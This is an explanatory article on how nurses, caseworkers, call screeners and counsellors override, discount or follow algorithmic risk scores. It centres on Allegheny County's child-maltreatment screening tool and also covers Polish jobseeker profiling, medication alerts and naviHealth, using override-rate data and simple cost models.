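# How frontline staff respond to algorithmic triage and ranking: overrides, workarounds and human oversight

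## What do triage and ranking systems ask of frontline staff?

Hospitals, welfare agencies and schools rarely have enough people to deal with every case at once, so they practise triage, sorting cases by urgency or need and taking some before others. For a long time staff did this by judgement, perhaps with a checklist. Many institutions now also use software that computes a risk score, a number from a statistical model that predicts a stated outcome for each case, such as a pupil dropping out. The score usually goes to frontline staff, meaning the nurses, caseworkers and teachers who deal directly with patients, clients or pupils and make or carry out the decision.

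Institutions usually keep a human decision-maker on purpose. A model works only from the records it receives, while a nurse can look at the patient and a caseworker can listen to the caller. But "a human makes the final decision" can describe very different jobs, depending on what the software shows and what happens if the human does nothing.

Staff who use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) do several of these jobs. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of suspected child maltreatment to investigate. The county's Department of Human Services, in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare, and the county has published its thresholds and procedures in unusual detail.

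### One report, from the telephone to the file

Pennsylvania law divides reports about children into two types. Counties must investigate every "child protective service" report, which alleges physical or sexual abuse. For "general protective service" reports, which cover neglect, truancy and drug use by parents, the county may send the report for investigation (screen it in) or close it without one (screen it out). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) exists only for this discretionary choice. General protective service reports made up roughly four in five reports in the periods covered by *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023).

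Suppose a teacher phones to report that two siblings, aged six and ten, keep coming to school hungry and unwashed. A call screener records the allegation and the names, checks them with the caller and against official records, and adds anyone else in the household. All of this goes into the county's case management system. Staff then generate the score with one click, which they must do before they finalise a decision, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Some families get no score because the county has only basic information about them, such as age and address. This was true of about a tenth of incoming reports in April 2017.

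The model behind the click predicts whether a judge will order the child removed from home within two years of the report. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the second version, which replaced the first in November 2018. They started with 45,801 records of children whose cases the county had investigated and 451 possible predictors, which included child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, and other details of the family and the report. They then used LASSO, a form of regression that adds up weighted predictors and sets the weights of the less useful ones to zero, which left 126 predictors in the model.

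The county's public page describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of "harm within two years". Removal and harm are different, since a child can be harmed without a court ever hearing about it. Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that a model like this might predict how the authorities respond to a family and miss the danger to the child. To check, they compared the scores with hospital records and found that higher scores were associated with more treatment for injuries. Screeners still have to remember that the score estimates the likelihood of removal, not of harm.

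The score is a rank from 1 to 20. The developers ranked the child records by predicted probability and divided them into twenty equal groups, so a 20 places a child in the top 5 percent. A 20 does not mean twice the risk of a 10, and the score alone does not give a probability. Each child in the household gets a score, whether or not the caller named that child as a victim, but the screener sees only the highest one.

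For some reports the screen shows no number. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out the current rules in April 2024, in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*:

| Highest score on the report | Ages of the children | What the screener sees | Preset decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one younger than 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Screen in |
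| 1 to 12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Screen out |
| Any other combination of score and ages | | The score | None |

(Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince give the age limit in the first row as 16 or under, a small difference that would matter to a family whose youngest child is 16.)

The two siblings' highest score is 14, which puts them in the last row. They would still be there if it were 9, because the six-year-old is too young for the low-risk protocol. If it were 18, the software would have preset an investigation. These boundaries are policy, and the county can change them without changing the model. Until October 2019, the low-risk protocol applied only when the score was 10 or less and every child was at least 12.

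Under those earlier rules, Vaithianathan and colleagues put 24 percent of reports in the high-risk protocol, 4 percent in the low-risk protocol and 72 percent in neither. Scores of 18 to 20 cover only 15 percent of child records. Much of the gap between 15 and 24 percent probably comes from the rule of showing the highest score, which gives a report on four siblings four chances to reach 18.

The screener then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. The supervisor has the caller's account, the score or protocol, and the screener's view, and may go against any of them. To close a report under the high-risk protocol, the supervisor must change the preset decision and write down a reason, and the department reviews such cases. The score bears on whether a family is investigated. If the report goes forward, the investigator who visits the family never sees the score, and the people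 who later decide whether to open a case or remove a child also work without it.

### Four forms of system

The siblings' score of 14 is shown only for information, and the software behaves the same way however much weight, if any, the screener gives it. The county also labels scores as low (1 to 9), medium (10 to 14) or high (15 to 20), but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince note that neither the labels nor the numbers trigger any action outside the two protocols.

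An alert appears only when a case crosses some threshold. A typical alert warns a hospital nurse that a patient's temperature, pulse and blood tests suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse has to act on the warning or dismiss it, often in the middle of other work. A nurse who has come to rely on alerts may also take the lack of one as a sign that the patient is fine.

A default is a decision that takes effect unless a staff member actively changes it. Both AFST protocols work this way. Vaithianathan and colleagues call them "nudges". They nudge staff by making it easier to agree, since staff do nothing extra to accept the default but must write a justification to close a high-risk report. The first version of the tool flagged its highest scores as "mandatory screen-ins", which was misleading because supervisors could overrule those too.

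A ranked list or filter determines which cases staff look at. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) gives examples from homelessness services, which rank clients for housing support, and from schools, which rank pupils by their risk of dropping out. New York City's child protection agency says its algorithms put cases in order for employees to review and that employees make the final decisions, according to Defector's sharply critical article *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*. That may be accurate, but it leaves out the cases employees never reach, such as when a caseworker runs out of time after the thirtieth name on a list and makes no decision about the rest.

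Many systems, including the AFST, combine these forms, which affects what people can later learn from the records. The file shows when a supervisor changes a default, but not when a screener ignores a score of 14, because that score carries no recommendation. A list also doesn't record which cases staff never reached. A log with few disagreements could therefore mean that staff trust the system, or that it gave them few chances to record disagreement.

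### When places are fixed

None of this would matter much if every family could have a visit and every patient a bed. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported in the AFST's first year that the county lacked the resources to investigate every call. The pressure has not eased since. Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in its *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025), estimated that neglect reports could rise by 20 to 30 percent within a year of federal cuts to food and health benefits, enough to overwhelm its caseworkers. (That document is a request for state money, so the department had every reason to stress the strain.)

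Moon and Guha work out what ranking does under a fixed budget. Suppose an agency has B places and serves people in order of category, highest priority first. Everyone in the top categories gets a place until the remaining places no longer cover a whole category. In that cutoff category, if the agency treats everyone alike, each person's chance is

(B − A) / n

where A is the number of people in all the higher categories and n is the number in the cutoff category. Everyone further down has no chance.

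If there are 100 places, with 60 people in the top category and 80 in the next, the 80 compete for the remaining 40 places and each has a 50 percent chance. Adding one person to the top category lowers that chance to 39/80, just under 49 percent, even though nothing about the 80 people has changed. The effect is starker when every person has an individual rank, because one person who rises past the cutoff pushes exactly one other person below it.

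Moon and Guha contrast this with a scheme that reserves a fixed share of places for each category. Growth in one category then does not affect the others, though people within each category still compete with each other.

Child protection fits the model loosely. The AFST protocols set thresholds and no quotas, so screening in one more family does not formally shut another out, although it does use hours that a caseworker would have spent elsewhere. In most triage, staff can see the person they move up the queue but usually do not know whose wait they have lengthened.

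### Discretion at the street level

Social scientists were studying how frontline staff ration help long before those staff were given risk scores. The standard account, Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), describes teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who meet the public directly and have wide discretion over benefits and punishments. They are trained to respond to each person individually, and hold that as an ideal, but they have huge caseloads, too few resources, uncertain methods and unpredictable clients. So they invent routines for handling people in bulk, which are fair enough at best and at worst slide into favouritism and stereotyping.

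Lipsky's larger claim is that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature can leave neglect investigations to the county's discretion, and call screeners and their supervisors then decide, dozens of times a day, which children get a visit. Together, those decisions are the county's policy on neglect as families experience it. Lipsky mostly blames the structure of the work, rather than the workers, for what goes wrong. He also wrote in 1980 that society was not ready to hand decisions about people over to machines.

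The AFST is partly an attempt to narrow this discretion, as one of the department's stated aims is to make screeners use data more consistently. But screeners still work under the conditions Lipsky described. In 2019 the call centre had 23 screener positions, with as few as four people on duty on weekend evenings. A typical report took 30 to 60 minutes to process, and screeners had to fit considering the score into that time.

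### What staff can do with a score

An override is a recorded decision that departs from the system's recommendation or default. A supervisor who closes a high-risk report about a fifteen-year-old's truancy, and writes down why, has overridden the AFST. The concurrence rate is the share of recommendations that staff accept, and the override rate is the remainder. The *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) reports a concurrence rate of 61 percent for the "mandatory" flag in the tool's first version.

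Discounting means giving a score little or no weight, whether or not the score is right. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) describes caseworkers who ignored mid-range scores and attended only to the extremes. Staff can override a score without discounting it, and discount it without overriding it. A supervisor may study a score closely and then override it, or ignore it and happen to reach a decision that matches it.

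Automation bias, the opposite failing, means following a system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a caller might describe an eight-year-old left alone for whole nights. The screen shows the low-risk protocol by default, and the supervisor accepts it even though the call alone justified a visit. The term applies only when the advice is wrong, so it does not cover a supervisor who saves time by accepting a sound default.

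A workaround is an informal way of reaching a goal that the official system blocks, delays or does not provide for. In late 2017, when Allegheny's call screeners were short-staffed and facing more calls than usual, they stopped following the full procedure. They sorted incoming reports as serious, possibly serious or probably not serious, which is the kind of device Lipsky had in mind. Some reports in the last group waited a week or two before anyone ran the AFST, and some of those then scored as high-risk. No file recorded an override, because there was not yet a score to override. Frontline managers did not report the practice, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services later admitted that it had been lucky to notice.

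## How often do staff override the system, and what drives the rate?

Published override rates range from under 1 percent of recommendations to more than 90 percent. Some of that variation reflects real differences in how staff behave, but much of it comes from what the software requires them to do, how hard it is for them to refuse a recommendation, and choices about which cases to count.

### Published rates

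The most detailed figures are for the AFST. Its first version flagged a report for automatic screen-in when at least one child scored 18 or more for predicted removal from home. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published a 61 percent concurrence rate for those flags from 1 December 2016 to 29 November 2018, which means staff overrode 39 percent. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff screened in 66 percent of cases with the same flag from August 2016 to December 2017 and overrode 34 percent.

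The two periods overlap, so the gap may partly reflect which cases each source counted. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded reports on families already under investigation, because staff had no decision to make about them. The county gave its figure in a footnote and listed no exclusions. Until September 2017 the county usually screened out new reports on families with open cases, so counting those reports would overstate how often staff chose to override the system.

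In the tool's second version, reports on families with open cases push the figure the other way. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that 82 percent of children under the high-risk protocol had their reports screened in, as the default prescribed. That figure includes families with open cases, and from July 2019 the county routinely sent most new reports on those families to a full investigation. After adjusting for the mix of cases, the evaluators put the figure at 77 percent. They also counted children rather than reports, so a report on four siblings counts four times.

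Staff in Poland's job centres overrode their system far less often. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles by "employment potential", and the profile determined what help each person could apply for. About a third of jobseekers were put in the third profile, and they could apply for almost none of it. Counsellors could change a person's profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

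Doctors who order drugs by computer are at the other end of the range. They dismiss most of the software's warnings about allergies, duplicate orders and drugs that interact badly. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates of roughly 46 to 96 percent. *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2018) found a rate of about 73 percent among hospital prescribers.

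Override rates in two Spanish systems look more like the Polish system's. Police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence, and the estimate guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the risk level if they think the software has understated it. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group, reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the software's level about 95 percent of the time. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or turn violent, which can affect leave and parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from its result in about 3 percent of cases.

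| System | Override rate | Denominator | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFST, first version, automatic screen-in flag | 39% | Flagged reports | Dec 2016 to Nov 2018 | Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
| AFST, first version, same flag | 34% | Flagged cases in which staff had a choice | Aug 2016 to Dec 2017 | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| AFST, second version, high-risk default | 18% (23% adjusted) | 5,113 children, counted once per episode | Oct 2019 to Oct 2020 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
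| AFST, second version, low-risk default | 19% (25% adjusted) | 1,741 children, counted once per episode | Oct 2019 to Oct 2020 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
| Polish jobseeker profiles | 0.58% | All profiling cases | Ministry report of 2015 | Polish labour ministry |
| Medication alerts, 23 studies | About 46 to 96% | Alerts shown | Review of 2020 | Poly and colleagues |
| Medication alerts, hospital inpatients | About 73% | Alerts shown | Study of 2018 | Nanji and colleagues |
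| VioGén | About 5% | Police risk assessments | Audit of 2022 | Eticas |
| RisCanvi | About 3% | Prison risk assessments | News report of 2021 | La Vanguardia |

(An "episode" is a report, or a cluster of reports on the same child within 14 days of one another.)

The medication and Spanish rows are approximate. They show roughly how large the contrast is, but they aren't precise enough to compare rates a few points apart. The table also describes past practice. The Allegheny counts stop in October 2020, and the Polish government decided to scrap its system by the end of 2019.

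The rows also describe different acts, so it would be odd if their rates were the same. A doctor who dismisses an alert carries on with an order they had already decided to place, whereas a Polish counsellor who changed a profile was reversing, under their own name, a result the software had already produced.

### A different count, a different answer

Another widely repeated figure for Allegheny comes from Carnegie Mellon University research, which found that staff disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time. The Associated Press reported the research in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). County officials replied that staff can always override the tool, and called the research "hypothetical".

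Staff can disagree with a score of 14 only once someone has decided what action it recommends. The Carnegie Mellon team compared staff decisions with those of a hypothetical, fully automatic tool, which appears to have screened in every child in the "high" band for investigation. The tool would have screened in 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, exactly the shares of each group in that band. If the one-third disagreement rate rests on the same rule, a different cut-off would have produced a different rate from the same staff decisions.

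The choice of records mattered as much. After the team finished its paper, the county told them that its own analyses used different data and exclusions, and sent an updated file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all the analyses on that file in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The number of children fell from 51,750 to 35,697. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have decided accurately for 51.0 percent of children, compared with 46.5 percent for staff using it. In the new analysis, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any clear conclusion about which was more accurate.

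Whether staff appear right to override can therefore depend on which rows someone deleted from the data before the analysis. The team's main findings on racial disparity held after the change, but the accuracy comparison bears most directly on overrides.

### Two sites with the same override rate

Suppose a system gives each of two sites 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If staff at each site override 100 recommendations, both sites have an override rate of 10 percent.

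| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Errors after staff have decided | 40 | 180 |

At site A, staff accept 20 wrong recommendations and override 20 correct ones, which leaves 40 errors. At site B, they accept 90 wrong recommendations and override 90 correct ones, which leaves 180. If staff at site B had accepted every recommendation, there would have been only 100 errors.

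A manager who wants to know which kind of site this is needs two other rates:

- the share of wrong advice corrected, which is 80 percent at site A and 10 percent at site B;
- the share of right advice overturned, which is about 2 percent at site A and 10 percent at site B.

Staff at site B override good and bad advice at the same rate, 10%, as they would if they chose cases at random. Their overrides are therefore worthless as scrutiny, even though the rate looks moderate and sensible.

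The arithmetic works for any system that gives yes-or-no advice. Let W be the number of wrong recommendations and R the number of right ones, let c be the share of wrong advice that staff correct, and let v be the share of right advice that they overturn. The number of errors left is

W(1 − c) + Rv

and staff reduce the number of errors only if cW is greater than vR. When right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, as they do here, c has to be more than nine times v. That is a demanding standard. Staff who correct half of all wrong advice still make matters worse if they overturn more than about 6 percent of the right advice. And the better the system gets, the more selective they have to be. (This counts every error as equally bad, which is rarely true. A missed case of serious neglect is worse than an unnecessary visit, so staff might reasonably accept many needless visits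 to prevent one miss.)

Studies of medication alerts usually report the share of overrides that expert reviewers judge appropriate. Poly and colleagues found values from about 29 percent to 100 percent across studies, and Nanji and colleagues found about 60 percent. By Nanji and colleagues' rounded figures, doctors overrode 73 of every 100 alerts, around 44 of them appropriately and 29 not. So a high override rate can include a lot of both good and bad judgement.

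But even this measure leaves out the bad alerts that doctors followed. If staff at a hypothetical site C overrode five of the 1,000 recommendations and were right all five times, reviewers would judge 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, but staff would still have followed 95 wrong recommendations.

Real figures for the two rates are scarce. The AFST is a partial example, because a software fault miscalculated some of the scores that staff saw. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff overrode 43 percent of the flags that should not have appeared, compared with 34 percent of all flags, which implies a rate somewhat below 34 percent for correctly calculated ones. Staff did distinguish between the two, though not by a wide margin. A "wrong" flag here means only one based on a miscalculated score, whether or not the family needed investigation.

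That gap between a correct calculation and a correct decision is the main reason the rates are so hard to measure. If a supervisor closes a report, no investigator visits, and the county may never learn what a visit would have found. The county's evaluators used a proxy, treating a new report within two months as a sign that closing the earlier one had been a mistake. This proxy depends on someone making another report. Stapleton and colleagues add that a decision to investigate can affect whether a child later enters foster care, which is the outcome the tool predicts. They also argue that the tool's target is the wrong standard for judging staff, who often weren't trying to predict foster care.

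### What staff would have done anyway

Staff concurred with the flag 61 percent of the time, but they would have reached most of those decisions without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated which reports from before the tool's launch would have earned the flag, and found that staff had screened in 58 percent of them. After the launch, staff screened in 71 percent of the reports that qualified for a flag on a correct calculation. The tool therefore raised the screen-in rate for these reports by about 13 points.

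Staff screened in different reports than before, but the overall share stayed near 45 percent, probably because the county investigates about as many cases as it has the staff to handle.

The second version allows a more informative comparison because only some scores set a default. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated how often staff screened in similar children before any tool existed and under the second version, adjusting for age, race, history and other differences.

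| Score group | Default | Before any tool | Second version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | Screen out | 33.0% | 25.5% | −7.4 |
| Low score | None | 33.6% | 29.0% | −4.6 |
| Medium score | None | 44.6% | 40.8% | −3.9 |
| High score | None | 52.8% | 51.6% | −1.2 |
| High-risk protocol | Screen in | 55.8% | 77.2% | +21.4 |

(Some changes differ from the subtraction by a tenth because of rounding.)

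The last two rows suggest that the default influenced staff more than the score did. Staff who saw a high score with no default attached investigated about as often as their predecessors had with no score, and the small fall could be chance. Where the software preset an investigation, the rate rose by 21 percentage points. If staff had been responding to the score itself, there should have been at least some rise for scores just below the line. The default may not explain the whole increase, since children above the line do have higher predicted risk and the words "high-risk protocol" are more alarming than a 16. Still, a modest difference in risk is unlikely to explain why the rate rose by 21 points above the line and not at all just below it.

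The default for low-risk reports had much less effect. Staff moved 7 points towards closing them, only about 3 points more than for low scores with no default. A plausible explanation is that supervisors fear being blamed if they close a report and the child later comes to serious harm. An unnecessary visit seldom makes the news, so following the high-risk default is safer for them.

None of these findings comes from an experiment. The later period began more than three years after the earlier one ended, the county changed several other policies in between, and the pandemic began halfway through the later period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince controlled for what they could, but they say they cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

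### The cost of an override

A simple model ties these findings together. A worker overrides when

p × G > C

where p is the chance, in the worker's own estimation, that the advice is wrong, G is the gain from correcting it, as the worker values it, and C is the personal cost of overriding. Put another way, the worker needs to be at least C/G sure that the advice is wrong.

Suppose a counsellor would spend up to an hour of her own time to correct a client's profile if she knew it was wrong. If the change takes six minutes, she will make it whenever she thinks the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent. Suppose the agency then requires a written justification and she also expects an awkward conversation with her manager, which together put her off as much as another 24 minutes of work would. She will now change the profile only when she thinks the chance of a mistake is above 50 percent,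 even though she trusts the software no more than before and is just as good at spotting its mistakes.

Institutions can make overriding the system harder or easier in several ways, most of which they introduce for other reasons. Defaults make it take more effort to refuse a recommendation than to accept it. Requiring a written justification adds work and leaves a record with the worker's name on it. Supervisor sign-off means that the worker has to persuade someone else. Under the first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), call screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report, while the software already supported a decision to follow the flag.

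When workers have little time per case, any extra step is a greater burden, and they have less chance to notice that something is off, which lowers p. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (Hornby Zeller Associates, 2018) reports that before the county introduced the tool, screeners said they usually took 25 to 35 minutes to gather information and write up a report. Searching the county's combined records took 10 to 15 minutes, and sometimes hours for a family with a long history. Those searches are also how a screener would find out that a score had missed something.

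Targets discourage overrides even when each one is easy to make. Fear of blame can raise or lower the override rate, as the two Allegheny defaults suggest, depending on which mistake the organisation punishes.

General doubts about a system do not translate directly into overrides, because a screener can believe that one score in ten is badly off without knowing whether the score for a particular case is wrong. When Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed 18 of the county's call screeners in 2017, only half said they were confident in the tool's ability to assess risk accurately. Seventy-two percent said scores occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they did a moderate amount of the time.

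The model leaves out the damage from an override that turns out to be mistaken. If H is the harm from overturning good advice, the worker should override when

pG − (1 − p)H > C

which matters a great deal in child protection, where H might be a child left in danger. It matters less for a medication alert if the doctor has already checked the patient's allergy record. Many alerts concern risks that the doctor knows about, so p is high, and dismissal takes a click or two, so C is tiny. High override rates are what the model predicts there, with no need to suppose that doctors are careless.

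It also predicts that raising C will first discourage the weakest overrides, those based only on a suspicion, so the remaining overrides will more often be right. A manager who tracks the share of overrides judged appropriate will see it rise and may conclude that the new justification form is working, even though staff are correcting fewer of the system's mistakes than before.

### Poland

Conditions in the Polish system were nearly the worst possible for overriding, so the model should predict very few overrides there. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that the system recorded all profile changes, and the ministry could inspect them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

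The counsellors lacked time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, and the national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes. The profile depended on 24 questions, and the computer filled in eight from existing records, which left the counsellor about 20 seconds for each of the other 16. In 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

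Counsellors also saw little to gain from overriding a profile. Moving out of the third profile could give a jobseeker access to training or a subsidy. But the reform also gave job centres with better results more money, which managers could distribute as bonuses, so staff had a reason to concentrate on people who were likely to find work anyway. Jobseekers could not appeal against their profile, and some of those interviewed by researchers did not know they had been profiled.

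The override rate was only 0.58 percent, even though confidence in the software was low. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. If trust had driven the override rate, the rate should have been much higher.

Of the counsellors, 49.3 percent had changed a profile at least once. This is consistent with the low overall rate, because a counsellor who profiled 234 people and changed 0.58 percent of the profiles would make one or two changes. About half the counsellors therefore knew from experience how to override the software but hardly ever did, so not knowing how can't explain why they did it so rarely.

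Official guidance may have influenced which overrides counsellors felt safe making. The ministry's training material said they could change the result when they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and answers, out of concern that people would cheat to get help. This gave counsellors a ready justification for overriding the result against the client, but not for correcting a crude questionnaire in the client's favour.

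All of this agrees with the model, but another possible explanation for the rate is that counsellors did not need the override button. Jobseekers heard the questions as open-ended, and counsellors chose which of the software's fixed answers to tick. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and that some worked around it without a visible correction. Under the model, a worker who sees a wrong result will pick the easiest way to fix it. Making the official override harder to use may therefore reduce the number of corrections logged, while some of the decisions stay the same.

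Practice also varied from place to place, although every office had the same software and the same green warning. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. C can account for some of that variation, since a relaxed manager lowers it, but probably not all. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, sorts the influences on Polish counsellors into four types: policy, organisation, technology and professionalism. A counsellor who thinks that judging a person's situation is the point of the job might override even at a personal loss. The model can explain this only by assuming that she values G very highly, and with assumptions like that it risks being able to explain any behaviour.

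A proper test would change one obstacle to overriding and leave the rest alone, for example by removing the justification box in half the job centres for three months. Poland never ran such a trial before its system ended. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had breached the constitution by deciding for itself what data the profiling would use, instead of having this set out in an act of parliament. The government then moved to abolish the system.

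### naviHealth

The American company naviHealth managed care after hospital stays for private insurers that provide coverage under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimated how many days a patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Its case managers followed patients' progress and discussed when coverage should end.

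In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected, down from an earlier target of 3 percent. Employees who missed the target could be disciplined or fired. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

A target of this kind leaves almost no room for judgement. If it applied to a whole caseload, a case manager with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, would have 1,000 predicted days and ten days of slack. One patient with a bad infection could use that up. Any further extension would then count against the case manager unless another patient left early. Each override leaves less slack for the next, however strong the medical grounds, so overrides can become rare even if nobody forbids them.

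UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict did not make coverage decisions. The company described it as a guide that helped inform families and care providers about the help a patient might need, and said that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That could be true of the formal procedure even if staff kept to the target because they could lose their jobs for missing it.

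Families of patients filed a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota the same month. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the families' allegations were true.

The naviHealth case is weaker evidence for the model than the Polish one. It documents a high C in unusual detail, but no override rate has been published to compare with it, and former employees who talk to reporters may have had worse experiences than most. The case does add a different mechanism, because naviHealth's managers, according to STAT, measured the total, whereas the Polish ministry made staff explain each override.

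### What the logs miss

An override log records only refusals of results the software has already produced, but staff can act on their disagreement earlier. A Polish counsellor could change a profile before it appeared by ticking a different answer, and the ministry's statistics would then count the profile as accepted.

A concurrence rate based on final decisions can also miss disagreement among staff. If a call screener in Allegheny wants to close a flagged report but the supervisor insists on an investigation, the case is counted as acceptance, even though the screener thought the software was wrong. A supervisor may also reject a flag for a reason that has little to do with whether the score was right, such as an investigator having visited the family the week before.

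The logs are just as poor a guide to how much attention staff pay. A doctor who reads an alert, checks the patient's kidney function and decides to proceed leaves much the same entry as one who dismisses it unread. Some systems ask for a reason, but a doctor in a hurry can pick the first one on the menu. Acceptances usually have no recorded reason, since neither Allegheny's supervisors nor Poland's counsellors had to explain them. Auditors who rely on these records can examine every refusal in detail but learn almost nothing about the far larger number of cases in which staff accepted the recommendation.

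## When do staff follow advice that is wrong?

Automation bias includes errors of commission, in which staff act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss what the system did not flag. It first drew attention in aviation, where pilots came to rely on cockpit alerts instead of looking for trouble themselves.

Omissions are harder to find afterwards, because a problem that nobody flagged and nobody pursued often leaves no record.

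To measure either error, researchers need to know which advice was wrong without relying on what staff decided. They can plant errors in a laboratory, but elsewhere they depend on chance to make wrong advice identifiable, as happened in Allegheny County.

### The scoring fault in Allegheny

The first version of the AFST looked up a family's history in the county's databases each time a screener ran it. For some predictors the lookup wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier reports might be scored as having none. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) dates the repair to February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. Screeners did not know about the fault during that time.

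After the county discovered the error, researchers could compare the displayed score with the score that correct records would have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this in their 2020 paper and again in a later one with a fuller statistical model. The later paper covers 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 on which staff had a real choice. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and exactly right in 22 percent, though most of the errors were small.

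The fault also affected the automatic screen-in flag:

| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Report should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Report should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared did not, while false flags were very rare. The fault was therefore a thorough test of whether staff overlook cases the system fails to flag (omission), but almost no test of whether they act on false flags (commission).

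Screeners relied on more than the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) looked at reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15. Staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that band. When a report should have been flagged, staff screened it in at much the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

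The later paper gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that screeners spotted the bad scores. It compares reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. If staff had corrected every error perfectly, they would have been equally likely to screen in underestimated and correctly scored reports. Instead, the odds of being screened in were about 70 percent higher for underestimated reports. Staff would not overcorrect that much on purpose, so the families in those reports were probably at greater risk in ways that even the correct score missed.

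The fault makes that likely because it did not affect families at random. A lookup that wrongly returned zero mattered only for families with a history, and screeners could read that history themselves in the same databases. Screeners who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, so De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence that screeners did not blindly obey the score, but not as evidence that anyone noticed a mistake.

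The evidence on false flags is weaker and less reassuring. Staff overrode them somewhat more often than flags in general, but with about 41 cases the override rate has a margin of error of some 15 points either way, and the difference could easily be chance. De-Arteaga and colleagues' later model compares falsely flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. In that model, a false flag and the inflated score that came with it raised the odds of an investigation about two and a half times. The families that investigators visited after a false flag were also less likely to end up with services. Neither result met the strict threshold the researchers set, and they call the tendency towards automation bias slight.

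These comparisons are consistent with each other if staff investigated more often with a false flag than they would have without one, and perhaps less often than when the flag was right. The false flag may well have had this effect because staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report. But it also told them that the family was in the highest-risk group, and the two effects can't be separated with only 41 cases.

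### Senior and junior screeners

Many of the screeners in that study had learned the job before there was a score and knew how to read the county's raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would cope as well.

Cheng and Chouldechova took up the question with 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided the 76 screeners by experience:

- 11 senior screeners had handled at least 300 reports before the launch and 300 after it;
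- 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300;
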